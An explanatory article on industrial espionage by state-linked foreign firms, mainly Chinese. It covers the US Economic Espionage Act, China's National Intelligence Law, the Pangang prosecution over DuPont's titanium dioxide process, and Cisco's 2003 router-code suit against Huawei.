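# State-Linked Foreign Firms as Industrial Espionage Actors

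## What makes a company state-linked, and what the law asks

State-linked foreign firms are companies tied to a government through ownership, money, orders, law or shared aims. Prosecutors, competitors and intelligence agencies have accused some of them of stealing technology abroad, including a process for making white paint pigment, wind turbine software, memory chip designs and, most recently, artificial intelligence models. Most of the accused companies are Chinese, and most of the public record comes from American courts.

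When a company takes a rival's technology that its own government also wanted, the company may have stolen for its own profit in a field the government happened to favour, or the government may have ordered the theft and used the company as cover. The difference matters to a court deciding whom to punish, and to a trade ministry deciding whether it faces one firm's crime or another country's policy. It also matters to AI developers, who plan their security around ranked classes of attacker, such as the five tiers defined by the think tank RAND, and need to know how much skill and money a firm that targets them can draw on.

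### Ties between a company and a government

Ownership is the easiest tie to check. A state-owned enterprise is a company in which a government holds a controlling stake, directly or through a chain of other companies. The Chinese steel and titanium producer Pangang Group is an example. A controlling owner can appoint and replace managers, but a share register doesn't show whether the owner took an interest in a particular purchase or theft.

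State funding also reaches private firms through grants, low-interest loans, guaranteed purchases and capital from state-backed investment funds. Because a grant usually pays for a named project, grant records can connect a government to a specific technology. Direct instructions from the government are a stronger tie and leave the least public trace. A legal duty to assist applies to every company under a government's jurisdiction, whoever owns it, and may go unused for years. The loosest tie is a shared industrial goal. A manager can read a published plan, see where subsidies and demand are heading, and decide what to steal without speaking to an official.

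A company can have only some of these ties. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, describes itself as owned by its employees, so disputes about its state links tend to focus on its funding and legal duties. Several governments keep lists of firms they regard as state-directed or military-linked, each with its own criteria.

### Five degrees of state involvement

A tie is a standing relationship. What a government did in a given theft is a separate matter, and it falls into one of five degrees:

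- The state benefits. The theft advances something the government wants, and nothing shows that any official knew of it.
- The state knows. Officials learn of the theft and let it pass.
- The state supports. The government owns or funds the company, or the project that uses the stolen technology.
- The state directs. Officials tell the company to get the technology.
- The state carries out the theft. Its own officers or hackers take the technology, and the company receives it.

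Cases in the middle of this scale are hard to classify because a state can support a firm without knowing about its espionage. A ministry can pay for a factory, for example, without knowing that the blueprints were stolen from a competitor.

A hypothetical case shows how the scale works. An engineer leaves an American maker of turbine seals with the design files on a memory stick and joins a foreign competitor, which soon sells a near-identical seal. At first, investigators know only that the competitor's government had listed turbine parts as a priority, so the state benefits from the theft. They then find that a ministry official was emailed a progress report with the American firm's drawings attached and did nothing, so the state also knows about it. Bank records show that the same ministry paid for the competitor's test rig, which means the state supports it. Next, investigators find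 a letter in which the ministry tells the competitor to recruit the engineer and have the drawings by June, which means the state directs it. Finally, a witness testifies that the engineer never carried the files out, and that an intelligence officer copied them from his laptop in a hotel room. On that account, the state carried out the theft.

The American firm lost the same drawings in every version, but the evidence differed, and it was harder to get for the higher degrees. The priority list was public, while the letter was in a ministry's files. Any degree an outsider assigns is therefore provisional. It could rise if the letter came to light, or fall if the email turned out to concern other drawings.

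### The two American offences

The main American statute, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, created two crimes of trade secret theft. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers ordinary commercial theft. Section 1831, titled *Economic espionage*, also requires that the thief intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. An instrumentality is roughly an arm of a foreign government, though the definition varies between US statutes. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) that not every foreign company qualifies, because the beneficiary needs a substantial connection to a foreign government.

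| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended beneficiary | Foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | Thief must intend it or know of it |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
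| Highest fine, individual | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Highest fine, organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| Approval by senior Justice Department officials | Required | Not required since 2001 |

The last of those fines is based on the secret's value to the organisation that stole it, including the research costs it avoided. For either crime, a court may instead impose a fine of twice the gain or loss, if that is more. The fixed sums were unchanged in a copy of the U.S. Code checked in June 2026.

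Both sections cover copying, attempts and conspiracies as well as theft. They also cover receiving or buying a secret while knowing it was stolen, so a company can be guilty without accessing the victim's computers.

The criminal charge in a trade secret case is a poor guide to how involved the state was. A conviction for economic espionage under section 1831 depends on what the thief intended or knew. Prosecutors do not have to show that any official asked for the secret or that the foreign government ultimately gained anything, so a thief can be convicted even if the state only stood to benefit. Conversely, a company that stole on direct orders from a ministry may face only section 1832 charges that never mention the ministry.

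Prosecutors have several reasons to leave a foreign state out of the charges. One is that they might lose. In 2012 a federal judge in Chicago convicted Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, although she had been working for a Chinese company that developed telecoms equipment for the Chinese military. The judge was not persuaded that she meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that she would. Economic espionage charges, brought under section 1831, also need approval from the top of the Justice Department. And proof that a government gave orders may come from intelligence sources that an agency does not want to expose at trial.

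When the defendant is a company, a prosecutor gains little by charging economic espionage, the more serious crime, instead of trade secret theft. Both crimes allow a fine of up to three times the secret's value to the company, so once that value exceeds about $3.3 million, the maximum fine is the same for both. The longer prison term for economic espionage matters only for individuals, and those who work for a foreign firm are often beyond the reach of American courts.

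### Chinese industrial policy as evidence

When prosecutors do link a case to the state, they often start with industrial policy, the government's choice of technologies that its firms should master. Two Chinese programmes recur in these cases. The 863 Program, named for its launch in March 1986, grew out of a proposal that four senior scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping. It paid research institutes and companies to work in fields such as biotechnology, space, information technology, automation, energy and new materials, until the government folded it into a broader research fund in 2016. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council (the Chinese cabinet) published in 2015, picked ten sectors, among them chips, robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and new materials. It set a goal for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. Officials largely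 stopped using the name in 2018, after it became a grievance in the trade dispute with the United States.

An 863 grant to the accused company for the technology in question shows state support. The inclusion of the company's sector in Made in China 2025 shows much less, because the plan's ten sectors cover most of advanced manufacturing, and nearly any theft by a Chinese industrial firm would match one of them. A narrower policy is stronger evidence. In the 2012 indictment of Pangang Group, prosecutors alleged that China had publicly identified a particular process for making titanium dioxide as a goal of scientific and economic policy (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft Offers Lessons*, 2012). Such an announcement helps to show that a thief knew who would benefit, but it doesn't establish whether the government knew about the theft.

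### The National Intelligence Law

The legal duty to assist rests mainly on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect on 28 June 2017. Under it, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Legislators amended the law in 2018, and *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, lists no later changes.

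On one reading, China's National Intelligence Law binds every Chinese firm to help its government spy. The strongest version of this claim appears in an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), which says the Communist Party announced that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) is more careful and more persuasive. It observes that the law leaves "intelligence" undefined, states no right to refuse, and provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand. The law also allows punishment of anyone who obstructs intelligence work, without distinguishing obstruction from a simple failure to help. Article 2 of the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), lists sustainable economic and social development among the interests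 that intelligence work should protect, which is broad enough to cover commercial technology.

On the other reading, Article 7 is a general clause that other laws limit. Those who hold this view stress the words "according to law". Huawei's lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun told the Financial Times that the law does not compel the company to conduct "malicious activities", which would breach the privacy protections in China's constitution. Zhang Yesui, a spokesman for the legislature, said in March 2019 that Beijing would never ask companies to break the law (Crismundo 2019, *Chinese gov't says it won't use firms to gather intelligence*). Eleven days later Li Keqiang, then premier, said that telling firms to spy was "not consistent with Chinese law" (Fox Business 2019, *Premier*).

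These assurances come from interested parties. Sinopsis's *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the independence of the Zhong Lun opinion, noting that the firm's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. The text of the law offers better support for the assurances. Article 11 describes the intelligence that the agencies should collect as information about foreign-linked activity that harms China's security and interests. That sounds like counter-espionage rather than the theft of a competitor's designs, although "interests" can be read broadly.

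Even the drafting history supports both sides. A May 2017 draft listed companies among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner saw the deletion as a softening. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, saw it as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organisation. Her reading allows the duty to extend to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies.

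Carlsson argues, more usefully, that the wording of Article 7 may not matter much. Chinese firms and citizens already found it hard to refuse the security services before 2017, because the courts are part of the same party-state, and that pressure rests more on power and custom than on any statute. Canada's intelligence service likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice, in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Article 7 is therefore reasonable evidence that a Chinese company could not easily refuse a request, but it doesn't show that anyone made one. It also cannot explain the best-known prosecutions, because the thefts alleged against Pangang, the turbine maker Sinovel, and Huawei in the T-Mobile case all predate the law.

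### A record made mostly in American courts

The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government a separate crime, so American prosecutors have a reason to investigate the state behind a company and to publish what they find. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also covers a foreign company acting abroad if someone commits one act on American soil to further the offence. American firms own much of the technology worth stealing, and China has large companies in the same industries and publishes lists of the technology it wants. The Justice Department added to the imbalance towards Chinese cases by running the China Initiative, a programme to seek them out, from 2018 to 2022.

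A sample gathered in this way cannot show how often Chinese firms steal compared with firms from elsewhere. Companies from friendly countries also steal. In 2011 a jury awarded DuPont $920 million against the South Korean manufacturer Kolon over the theft of its Kevlar technology. An appeals court threw out the award, but Kolon pleaded guilty in 2015. Prosecutors did not accuse the South Korean government.

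The sample also overrepresents thefts that were detected. DuPont learned that someone was selling its titanium dioxide process only because of an anonymous tip in 2010. A theft leaves no court file if nobody detects it or if the victim keeps quiet to protect its sales in China, and state agencies are presumably better than companies at avoiding detection. Many court files contain only the prosecution's side because foreign defendants often do not appear. Prosecutors who charge under section 1832 do not have to prove that a government was involved, so a court record that never mentions the state is weak evidence that the state had no role.

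## Pangang Group and DuPont's titanium dioxide process

In the Pangang case, prosecutors did name the state. In 2012 they charged the Sichuan-based Pangang Group and three of its subsidiaries with economic espionage under section 1831. American prosecutors had never used the Economic Espionage Act against a Chinese state-owned company. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, the California businessman who had sold Pangang the designs. The companies did not face a jury until July 2026, and the Justice Department dropped its case against them within a week.

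### The pigment and the process

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. Producers make it from titanium ore by one of two routes. In the sulfate route, the usual one in China when the case began, they dissolve the ore in sulfuric acid, which leaves a lot of acidic waste. In the chloride route, they react the ore with chlorine at high temperature to form titanium tetrachloride, purify that by distillation, and then react it with oxygen, which yields the pigment and releases the chlorine for reuse. The chloride route is cleaner and more efficient and makes better pigment, but it is hard to engineer because the equipment has to withstand hot, corrosive gases. The basic chemistry is public, but a newcomer lacks the plant drawings and operating know-how.

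DuPont invented the chloride route in the late 1940s and kept improving it. By 2012 it had the largest share of a world market worth roughly $12 billion a year, according to the Department of Justice press release *U.S. and Chinese Defendants Charged with Economic Espionage*. DuPont would not sell or license the technology to Chinese companies, most likely because a licence would have created new competitors.

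Chinese demand for the pigment grew with the economy in the 1990s, and China imported more than it exported because no Chinese company had a clean and efficient process of its own. The government named the chloride route a priority in the early 1990s, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the law firm Sidley's account of the prosecution.

### From Liew to the Chongqing factory

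Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Chinese officials gave Liew the task of obtaining DuPont's process and transferring it to China, as Judge Daniel Collins recounted in the first of his two appeal rulings in the case (Collins (2021), in *United States v. Pangang Group*). The evidence at Liew's trial, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets*, was weaker on this point. It showed that Liew met Chinese government representatives in the 1990s and learned from them that the chloride route was a priority, but not necessarily that they told him to steal it.

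Liew, a naturalised American citizen, ran USA Performance Technology, a small engineering consultancy in Oakland, with his wife Christina. He assembled a team of former DuPont employees. Robert Maegerle, an engineer at DuPont from 1956 to 1991, knew how to build titanium dioxide production lines and had detailed information about the company's plant at Kuan Yin in Taiwan. Tze Chao had worked at DuPont from 1966 to 2002.

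Prosecutors alleged that between 1998 and 2011 Liew signed contracts worth roughly $28 million with the Pangang companies and supplied them with DuPont's technology. Pangang used the material to design production lines in China. The largest project was a planned factory in Chongqing with a capacity of 100,000 tons. The subsidiary Pangang Group Titanium Industry was responsible for building it, and a sister trading company handled the finances. Both signed agreements with Liew's firm in 2009. Some of the money passed through the United States and Singapore into Chinese bank accounts held by Christina Liew's relatives.

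Pangang's guilt depends on whether it knew what it was buying. The most direct evidence prosecutors described concerns Hou Shengdong, vice director of the department that ran the chloride project. They alleged that Hou and other Pangang employees asked for DuPont blueprints as a condition of working on it. An innocent customer would have no reason to specify a competitor's drawings. But Hou was not tried with Liew, and was a fugitive when the jury gave its verdict.

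Prosecutors also alleged that, in parallel with Liew's operation, the Pangang companies arranged for unknown hackers to break into DuPont's computers and take chloride-route secrets. Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Faces U.S. Trial Over Stolen Secrets It Can't See* (2019) reported that prosecutors referred to "state-sponsored hacking" in a 2019 filing. If that were true, the state's own hackers might have carried out part of the theft. No court ruled on the allegation.

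### Liew's conviction and its aftermath

The FBI opened its investigation in March 2011, after DuPont reported the loss, and agents arrested Liew that August. DuPont had also sued him, and in his formal answer he falsely claimed that his designs used no information from the Kuan Yin plant. Chao pleaded guilty in March 2012 to conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

On 5 March 2014, after a seven-week trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted Liew and his firm of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and of several trade secret offences. It was the first time a federal jury had convicted anyone of economic espionage. The jury also found that Liew, Maegerle and the firm had sold DuPont's secrets to Pangang companies for more than $20 million. It convicted Maegerle only of trade secret theft and obstruction, because prosecutors had not accused him of intending to benefit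 China. In July, Judge Jeffrey White sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison.

On appeal, Liew argued that the process was no longer secret because DuPont had once sold a plant to Sherwin-Williams and a competitor with no duty of confidentiality had acquired some of the technology. The judges rejected this argument in 2017. Courthouse News reported their reasoning that DuPont had only to take reasonable measures to protect the information, and that the statute, as it stood when Liew acted, protected information not generally known to "the public". The legal commentary *Trade Secrets May Retain Protections Despite Disclosure to Single Competitor* (2017) highlighted the judges' finding that the trial judge did not commit plain error by failing to tell jurors that disclosure to one competitor with no duty of confidentiality ends secrecy.

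The espionage and trade secret convictions therefore stood. The judges did overturn Liew's convictions for witness tampering and conspiracy to obstruct justice. They reversed the conspiracy conviction because they saw his false answer to DuPont's lawsuit as an ordinary denial of liability. They also told the trial court to examine FBI agents' rough notes, which the defence believed contained evidence in its favour. In October 2018 White re-sentenced Liew to 12 years. In June 2020, when Liew was 62 and in hospital with COVID-19, the judge reduced the sentence to time served, in an order published as *United States of America v. Walter Liew*. Most accounts still give the original sentence of 15 years.

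### Serving a company that has no American address

A criminal case against a company begins with a summons, and Pangang's lawyers first challenged how prosecutors had delivered the company's summons. At the time, Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure required prosecutors to hand the summons to a suitable representative and also mail a copy to the company's address in the district or its main place of business in the United States. A foreign company with neither address could argue that prosecutors had no way to serve it.

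Prosecutors tried to serve the companies through an American affiliate. Pangang's trading arm had run a sales office in Petaluma, north of San Francisco, since 2003, and the court examined that connection in detail in its order in *United States v Pangang Group*. White repeatedly threw out the summonses. According to Courthouse News, he found that prosecutors had served the wrong defendants and had not met the mailing requirement.

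The Justice Department responded by proposing a change to the rule. The amended Rule 4, in force since 1 December 2016, drops the mailing requirement for foreign organisations and provides ways of serving them outside the United States. Prosecutors then delivered new summonses to Quinn Emanuel, the American law firm that had appeared in court for Pangang solely to dispute service. White accepted this service, and in August 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to intervene, reasoning that the companies plainly knew about the charges. The law firm O'Melveny observed in *Federal Appeals Court Refuses to Void Criminal Service of Process on Counsel* (2018) that the ruling puts pressure on any foreign company that knows of American charges to respond to them. Pangang pleaded not guilty in September 2018, more than six years after the grand jury had charged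 it.

### State enough to charge, but not to be immune

By 2016 prosecutors had narrowed the case against the companies to conspiracy and attempted economic espionage. They had dropped a count of conspiracy to commit ordinary trade secret theft, so they could no longer win a conviction without proving the foreign-benefit element.

Prosecutors named two kinds of beneficiary, the Chinese government and the Pangang companies, which they described as foreign instrumentalities. Under the second theory, a state-controlled company that steals purely for its own profit still commits economic espionage, because the company is the foreign beneficiary. This leaves almost no distinction between commercial theft by a state-owned enterprise and espionage for a state.

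In July 2019 Pangang's lawyers accepted, for the purposes of their motion, the allegation that the companies were instrumentalities of China. They argued that the court had to dismiss the case because foreign states and their instrumentalities generally have immunity in American courts. Prosecutors called Pangang an arm of the state when they defined the crime but an ordinary business when they discussed immunity.

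The argument failed because American law has several tests for when a company counts as part of a foreign state.

| Source of the test | What it decides | When a company qualifies | Pangang companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic Espionage Act | Whether a theft was for a foreign beneficiary | A foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it | Prosecutors alleged that all four qualified |
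| Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act | Immunity from civil suits | It is an organ of a foreign state, or the state directly owns most of its shares | Failed to show it (2021) |
| Federal common law | Immunity from criminal prosecution | It has functions comparable to those of a government department | Failed to show it (2025) |

Collins explained in his 2021 ruling that a company can meet the espionage statute's definition if a foreign government controls or sponsors it, even without owning shares, whereas the immunity statute depends on formal ownership. In 2003 the Supreme Court had denied immunity to companies that Israel owned through intermediate firms, because the state must directly own a majority of the shares. Pangang's three subsidiaries failed that test because Pangang Group stood between them and the state. The parent's position was less clear. It answered to SASAC, the agency that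 manages the Chinese central government's stakes in companies, but Pangang had offered no evidence about who held the shares. Prosecutors had earlier submitted evidence that SASAC owned all of Anshan Iron and Steel, which owned all of Pangang Group following a reorganisation in 2010. On that evidence, the Chinese state owned all of Pangang Group, but only indirectly, which does not meet the immunity statute's requirement.

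Pangang then presented evidence that the agency held the parent company directly, but White rejected it in February 2022, relying on a government expert. In a 2023 case about Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, the Supreme Court held that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal prosecutions. Immunity in a criminal case depends instead on common law, the rules judges have developed through their decisions.

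The Ninth Circuit applied those older rules in April 2025 in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (Collins, 2025). Both sides accepted a test from a 1965 legal restatement, under which a company shares a state's immunity if it performs functions comparable to those of a government department. The judges found that Pangang was an "ordinary commercial enterprise" that made steel and other metals. They found no evidence that it regulated anyone, employed only public servants, or had been set up to manage exclusive state property.

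Pangang's best argument was that espionage is something states do, and that its alleged theft had achieved a goal China had publicly announced. The judges distinguished an earlier case in which they had treated Qatar's alleged hacking of a critic as a sovereign act, partly because nobody claimed that Qatar had used the information commercially. They reasoned that any business, by contrast, can steal a rival's trade secrets to compete with it. They also held that a general benefit to the national economy does not turn a company's theft into a government function. Prosecutors had called the chloride route a "scientific and economic" priority. The Justice Department had noted in 2014 that titanium tetrachloride has military and aerospace uses, but prosecutors did not describe China's interest in those terms in the charges.

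The mismatch between the tests is defensible. The espionage statute concerns who was supposed to gain from a theft, and a government can gain through a company that it merely sponsors. Immunity protects governments from other countries' courts, and a pigment manufacturer does not need that protection. If the two definitions matched, a government could shield a company from prosecution by tightening control over it. Judges in early American cases also worried that immunity would give state-owned companies an unfair advantage over private competitors.

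The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling leaves some state-owned companies room to claim immunity. In 1952 a court excused the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company from a grand jury subpoena because Britain had created it to secure fuel for its navy, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished that case without rejecting it. A Chinese company with a comparable defence role might therefore have a better claim than Pangang, but some courts could still deny it immunity if its alleged conduct was commercial. The appeals court in New York did so when Halkbank's case returned to it, regardless of the bank's status.

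A state-owned defendant in a criminal case in the western states now has to overcome the second Pangang ruling, from 2025. Since the Halkbank decision, the first ruling's direct-ownership rule has mattered mainly in civil suits, although the court's broad reading of the espionage definition remains useful to prosecutors. Sidley's lawyers describe both rulings as the governing framework for prosecuting foreign state-owned companies, which overstates the first.

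### The trial and the dismissal

Pangang argued mainly about whether an American court could try it, and much less about what its employees had done. It denied the charges and argued, unsuccessfully, that the indictment did not describe an offence under the espionage statute. It also complained that it was unfair for prosecutors to let its lawyers read documents listing DuPont's secrets, at a government office, but not let the company see them. Prosecutors feared that Pangang would exploit the documents, and claimed in 2019 that it was already seeking patents based on the stolen process. A company that cannot examine the secrets it is accused of stealing will struggle to show that its engineers worked them out independently or found them in published sources.

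The trial opened on 7 July 2026 and was due to last a month. On 13 July prosecutors filed a notice dismissing the case with prejudice, which means they can never bring the same charges again. They gave no reason in the notice, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley approved the dismissal that day.

Former prosecutors found the midtrial dismissal very strange. Manuel Medrano called it "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026). Prosecutors normally discover that a case is too weak before trial, and they have an ethical duty to drop it if they no longer believe they can prove guilt. The case's age is a plausible reason for the dismissal, although the prosecutors already knew how old it was when they chose to start the trial. Some of the alleged conduct dated from 1998, and memories fade, as the lawyer David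 Ryan noted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026).

The timing of the dismissal also suggests a possible link to the government's late disclosure of some FBI interview notes that it had earlier told the defence did not exist. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ryan called the disclosure "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against linking it directly to the dismissal, because agents usually carry the substance of their rough notes into formal reports. It is unclear whether these were the notes at issue in Liew's appeal. Ryan saw no sign of a third possible cause, a change of policy towards China, and pointed out that the Justice Department was still emphasising cases about stolen intellectual property.

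Nobody outside the department knows the reason for the dismissal, so it is poor evidence about Pangang's guilt either way. It differs from the 2024 acquittal of the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, in which a judge decided that prosecutors had not proved their case. The rulings against Pangang are not evidence of guilt either, because judges assume an indictment's allegations are true when they consider a motion to dismiss it.

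The findings against Liew are more secure. A different jury convicted him in 2014, and his espionage and trade secret convictions survived an appeal. They establish that he sold DuPont's secrets to Pangang companies, and that he intended or knew that a foreign government or its instrumentality would benefit. They do not prove that Pangang's managers knew the designs were stolen, since a seller can deceive a buyer. Hou's alleged request for blueprints, if proved, would be strong evidence that they knew, but no jury convicted anyone at Pangang on that evidence.

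Pangang therefore ranks lower on the scale of state involvement than the indictment suggested. The Chinese government owned the company and wanted the technology, which amounts to state support. The claim that officials directed the theft rests mainly on the allegation that they gave Liew the task, but the trial evidence the Justice Department described in 2014 showed only that officials had told him what China wanted.

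## Cisco's 2003 suit against Huawei over router software

Cisco Systems, an American company and then the world's largest maker of networking equipment, sued Huawei in a Texas federal court on 23 January 2003. Unlike the prosecutors in the Pangang case, Cisco did not allege that the Chinese state was involved. Two months later Huawei admitted that its routers contained some of Cisco's code, but the companies settled before any court decided how it had got there. In 2026 a Brooklyn jury heard about the episode at the criminal trial where it convicted Huawei on some of the charges.

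### What a router's software does

A router passes packets of data between networks. It looks up each packet's destination in a table of routes and sends the packet out through the matching connection. The router's operating software builds this table by exchanging messages with neighbouring routers, using sets of rules called routing protocols, and updates it when a link fails. Any manufacturer can use the public protocols, but Cisco also had its own, including the Enhanced Interior Gateway Routing Protocol (EIGRP). Network engineers control a router by typing commands into its command-line interface.

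Cisco called its software the Internetwork Operating System, or IOS. A competitor starting from nothing needs years to write code for many protocols, make it work with other companies' machines, and find the faults that appear only in live networks. Copying the source code saves much of that work. Copying the commands and manuals lets engineers trained on Cisco routers run the new machines without retraining. A router that supports Cisco's EIGRP protocol can also join an existing Cisco network.

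IT World Canada reported that Huawei spent $342 million on research and development in 2001, spread across products from routers to mobile and optical equipment, while Cisco spent $3.8 billion in its 2001 financial year. This gap gave Huawei a motive to copy technology instead of developing its own. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought Huawei's low prices threatened to destroy the premium Cisco charged. Cisco therefore also had a motive to keep a cheaper competitor out, as Huawei complained from the start.

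### What Cisco claimed

Cisco (2003) accused Huawei of copying portions of the IOS source code into the Versatile Routing Platform (VRP), the operating system for Huawei's Quidway routers and switches. It also alleged that Huawei's user manuals included whole passages of Cisco's documentation, that Huawei had reproduced extensive parts of Cisco's command-line interface and help screens word for word, and that the products infringed at least five patents on routing protocols. *Cisco sues Chinese company; alleges IOS copying* (Waters, 2003) reported that Cisco wanted triple damages and a ban on sales.

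Copyright protects the particular expression in a program or manual, so Cisco had to show copying to prove its copyright claim. For the trade secret claim, it had to show that Huawei had acquired the source code improperly. Evidence of copying mattered less to the patent claim, because a company can infringe a patent without having seen the owner's product.

Cisco complained privately before it sued. Mark Chandler, then its general counsel, testified in Brooklyn in October 2026 that he had travelled to Shenzhen in December 2002 and met Huawei representatives, including its founder, Ren Zhengfei. According to World Journal's *華為案續審* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report on his testimony, Huawei's side replied that if Cisco explained which "colours" it owned, Huawei would avoid them in future, which astonished Chandler. However, he was recalling a conversation from almost 24 years earlier,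 and an offer to make changes was not an admission of wrongdoing. Huawei's lawyers pointed out that the company had rewritten its commands after the meeting and supplied revised manuals in June 2003.

### Telling copied code from independent work

Two programs that do the same job will look alike in places, so a resemblance is good evidence of copying only when the job doesn't explain it. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Huawei Technologies, Co., Ltd*, the Texas judge, Ward (2003), wrote that a court can infer copying if the defendant had access to the original and the programs share similarities that suggest copying. The court must then decide whether the copied parts are substantial and protected by law.

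Brian Jacklin, a former Cisco engineer, spent about a month in 2002 comparing a Huawei router's commands with Cisco's. He marked identical commands in yellow and very similar ones in light blue. When he testified in 2026, Huawei's lawyers objected that many of the matches belonged to public protocols that all manufacturers support, according to World Journal's *華為案思科工程師出庭作證* (2026). Jacklin answered that the protocols are public but each company writes its own commands and descriptions.

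Jacklin's stronger evidence came from three Cisco-owned protocols, in which he found more than 20 identical commands and more than 10 very similar ones. One, IGRP, was obsolete, and Cisco kept it only to support old equipment. Jacklin said he did not know why a Huawei router would need it. A manufacturer hoping to sell to customers with old Cisco equipment might have had a use for it, but that would not explain the identical wording. However, anyone could list a router's commands by typing a question mark, so the matches show that Huawei imitated the interface but not that it had the source code.

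Cisco found that Huawei's routers identified themselves to a network as Cisco machines, and argued that Huawei must either have copied the source code for another protocol or programmed the false identity deliberately (South China Morning Post's *Cisco expands Huawei charges*). Huawei admitted that it had used Cisco's identification number on purpose. It said in a filing that its tests had shown that Cisco routers performed worse when they detected a Huawei router (South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies copyright allegations*). Ward noted that such numbers are public and was not persuaded that Huawei had any aim other than compatibility.

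Shared mistakes are more revealing because programmers working separately rarely make the same ones, although a company that closely imitates a competitor's behaviour might reproduce a fault without seeing the code. Cisco said that Huawei's operating system contained text strings, file names and bugs identical to those in IOS. Cisco also alleged that Huawei had copied Cisco's test code, which did nothing in the finished product, according to CRN's *Cisco Sues Huawei In Patent, Copyright Dispute* (2003). An independent programmer would have no reason to write that code.

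The best evidence of copying is in the source code. Programmers write comments in it and arrange their lines with spaces, but converting source code into the machine code that runs on a router discards both. Nobody can recover them by taking the router apart, so a close match in comments and spacing means that the copier had the original source code. Checking for such a match required reading Huawei's source code alongside Cisco's.

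### Huawei's explanation

In March 2003 Huawei conceded that it had used Cisco's EIGRP code. It put the amount at 2%, but press reports differed on the total from which this was calculated. The South China Morning Post described it as the EIGRP module's share of VRP. Skelly (2003), in *3Com JV partner admits copying Cisco code*, reported it as a share of the 1.5 million lines that Cisco said Huawei had copied, which would be 30,000 lines. Cisco replied that the importance of the copied code far exceeded the percentage.

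Huawei explained the code's origin in sworn declarations. It said that in June 1999 someone outside the company gave a disk of router source code to an employee who worked on router development. As far as the employee knew, this person did not work for Cisco. The person did not ask for payment or say where the code came from. In July, the EIGRP code on the disk went to an engineer who was writing Huawei's own version of the protocol.

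EIGRP was Cisco's protocol, so working source code for it was very unlikely to have come from anyone else, and an engineer implementing the protocol should have realised that. Huawei's account also changed. In 2012 Charles Ding, its chief representative in the United States, said the code had come from a third-party "partner" and was already open on the internet, according to remarks quoted on Cisco's blog. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the employee did not know where the disk came from.

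Cisco suggested other ways Huawei might have obtained inside information. It told the court that Huawei had tried to recruit its engineers and had asked one employee for detailed information about a product, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. If true, these allegations would show that Huawei wanted inside knowledge, but they do not explain the disk.

Huawei stopped selling the disputed products in the United States, disabled some of the commands and began a redesign. Cisco complained that the machines still contained the code. The withdrawal cost Huawei little because it had shipped only about 640 routers and switches to the country, most for testing and demonstration. Its lawyer told the Brooklyn jury that it had recalled the routers and offered Cisco models as replacements (The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal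 trade secrets*). The defence blamed individual employees for the copying and said that managers had corrected the problem once they learned of it.

### The injunction and 3Com's request

On 6 June 2003 Ward granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to prevent harm before trial. He barred Huawei from using or selling, worldwide, an operating system derived from Cisco's EIGRP code, and barred anyone who had worked with that code from helping to write a replacement. He also banned Huawei from distributing the copied manuals and help files in the United States, and required Cisco to post a $5 million bond.

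Ward refused Cisco's request to cover the rest of the source code because Cisco had not shown that the copying extended beyond the EIGRP module. He also refused its request to cover the command-line interface because Cisco had not separated the parts that copyright protects from the ideas and standard elements that anyone may use.

The order did not establish that Huawei had stolen the EIGRP code. Under Texas law, Cisco had to show that Huawei had acquired it by improper means. Ward found the evidence on that point underdeveloped but decided he did not need to settle it yet. Huawei had already promised to stop selling the code, so an injunction would do it little harm, while Cisco could lose a great deal if the code got out. Because of this imbalance, he accepted weaker proof than he would otherwise have required. He added that nothing in his opinion was a finding on the merits.

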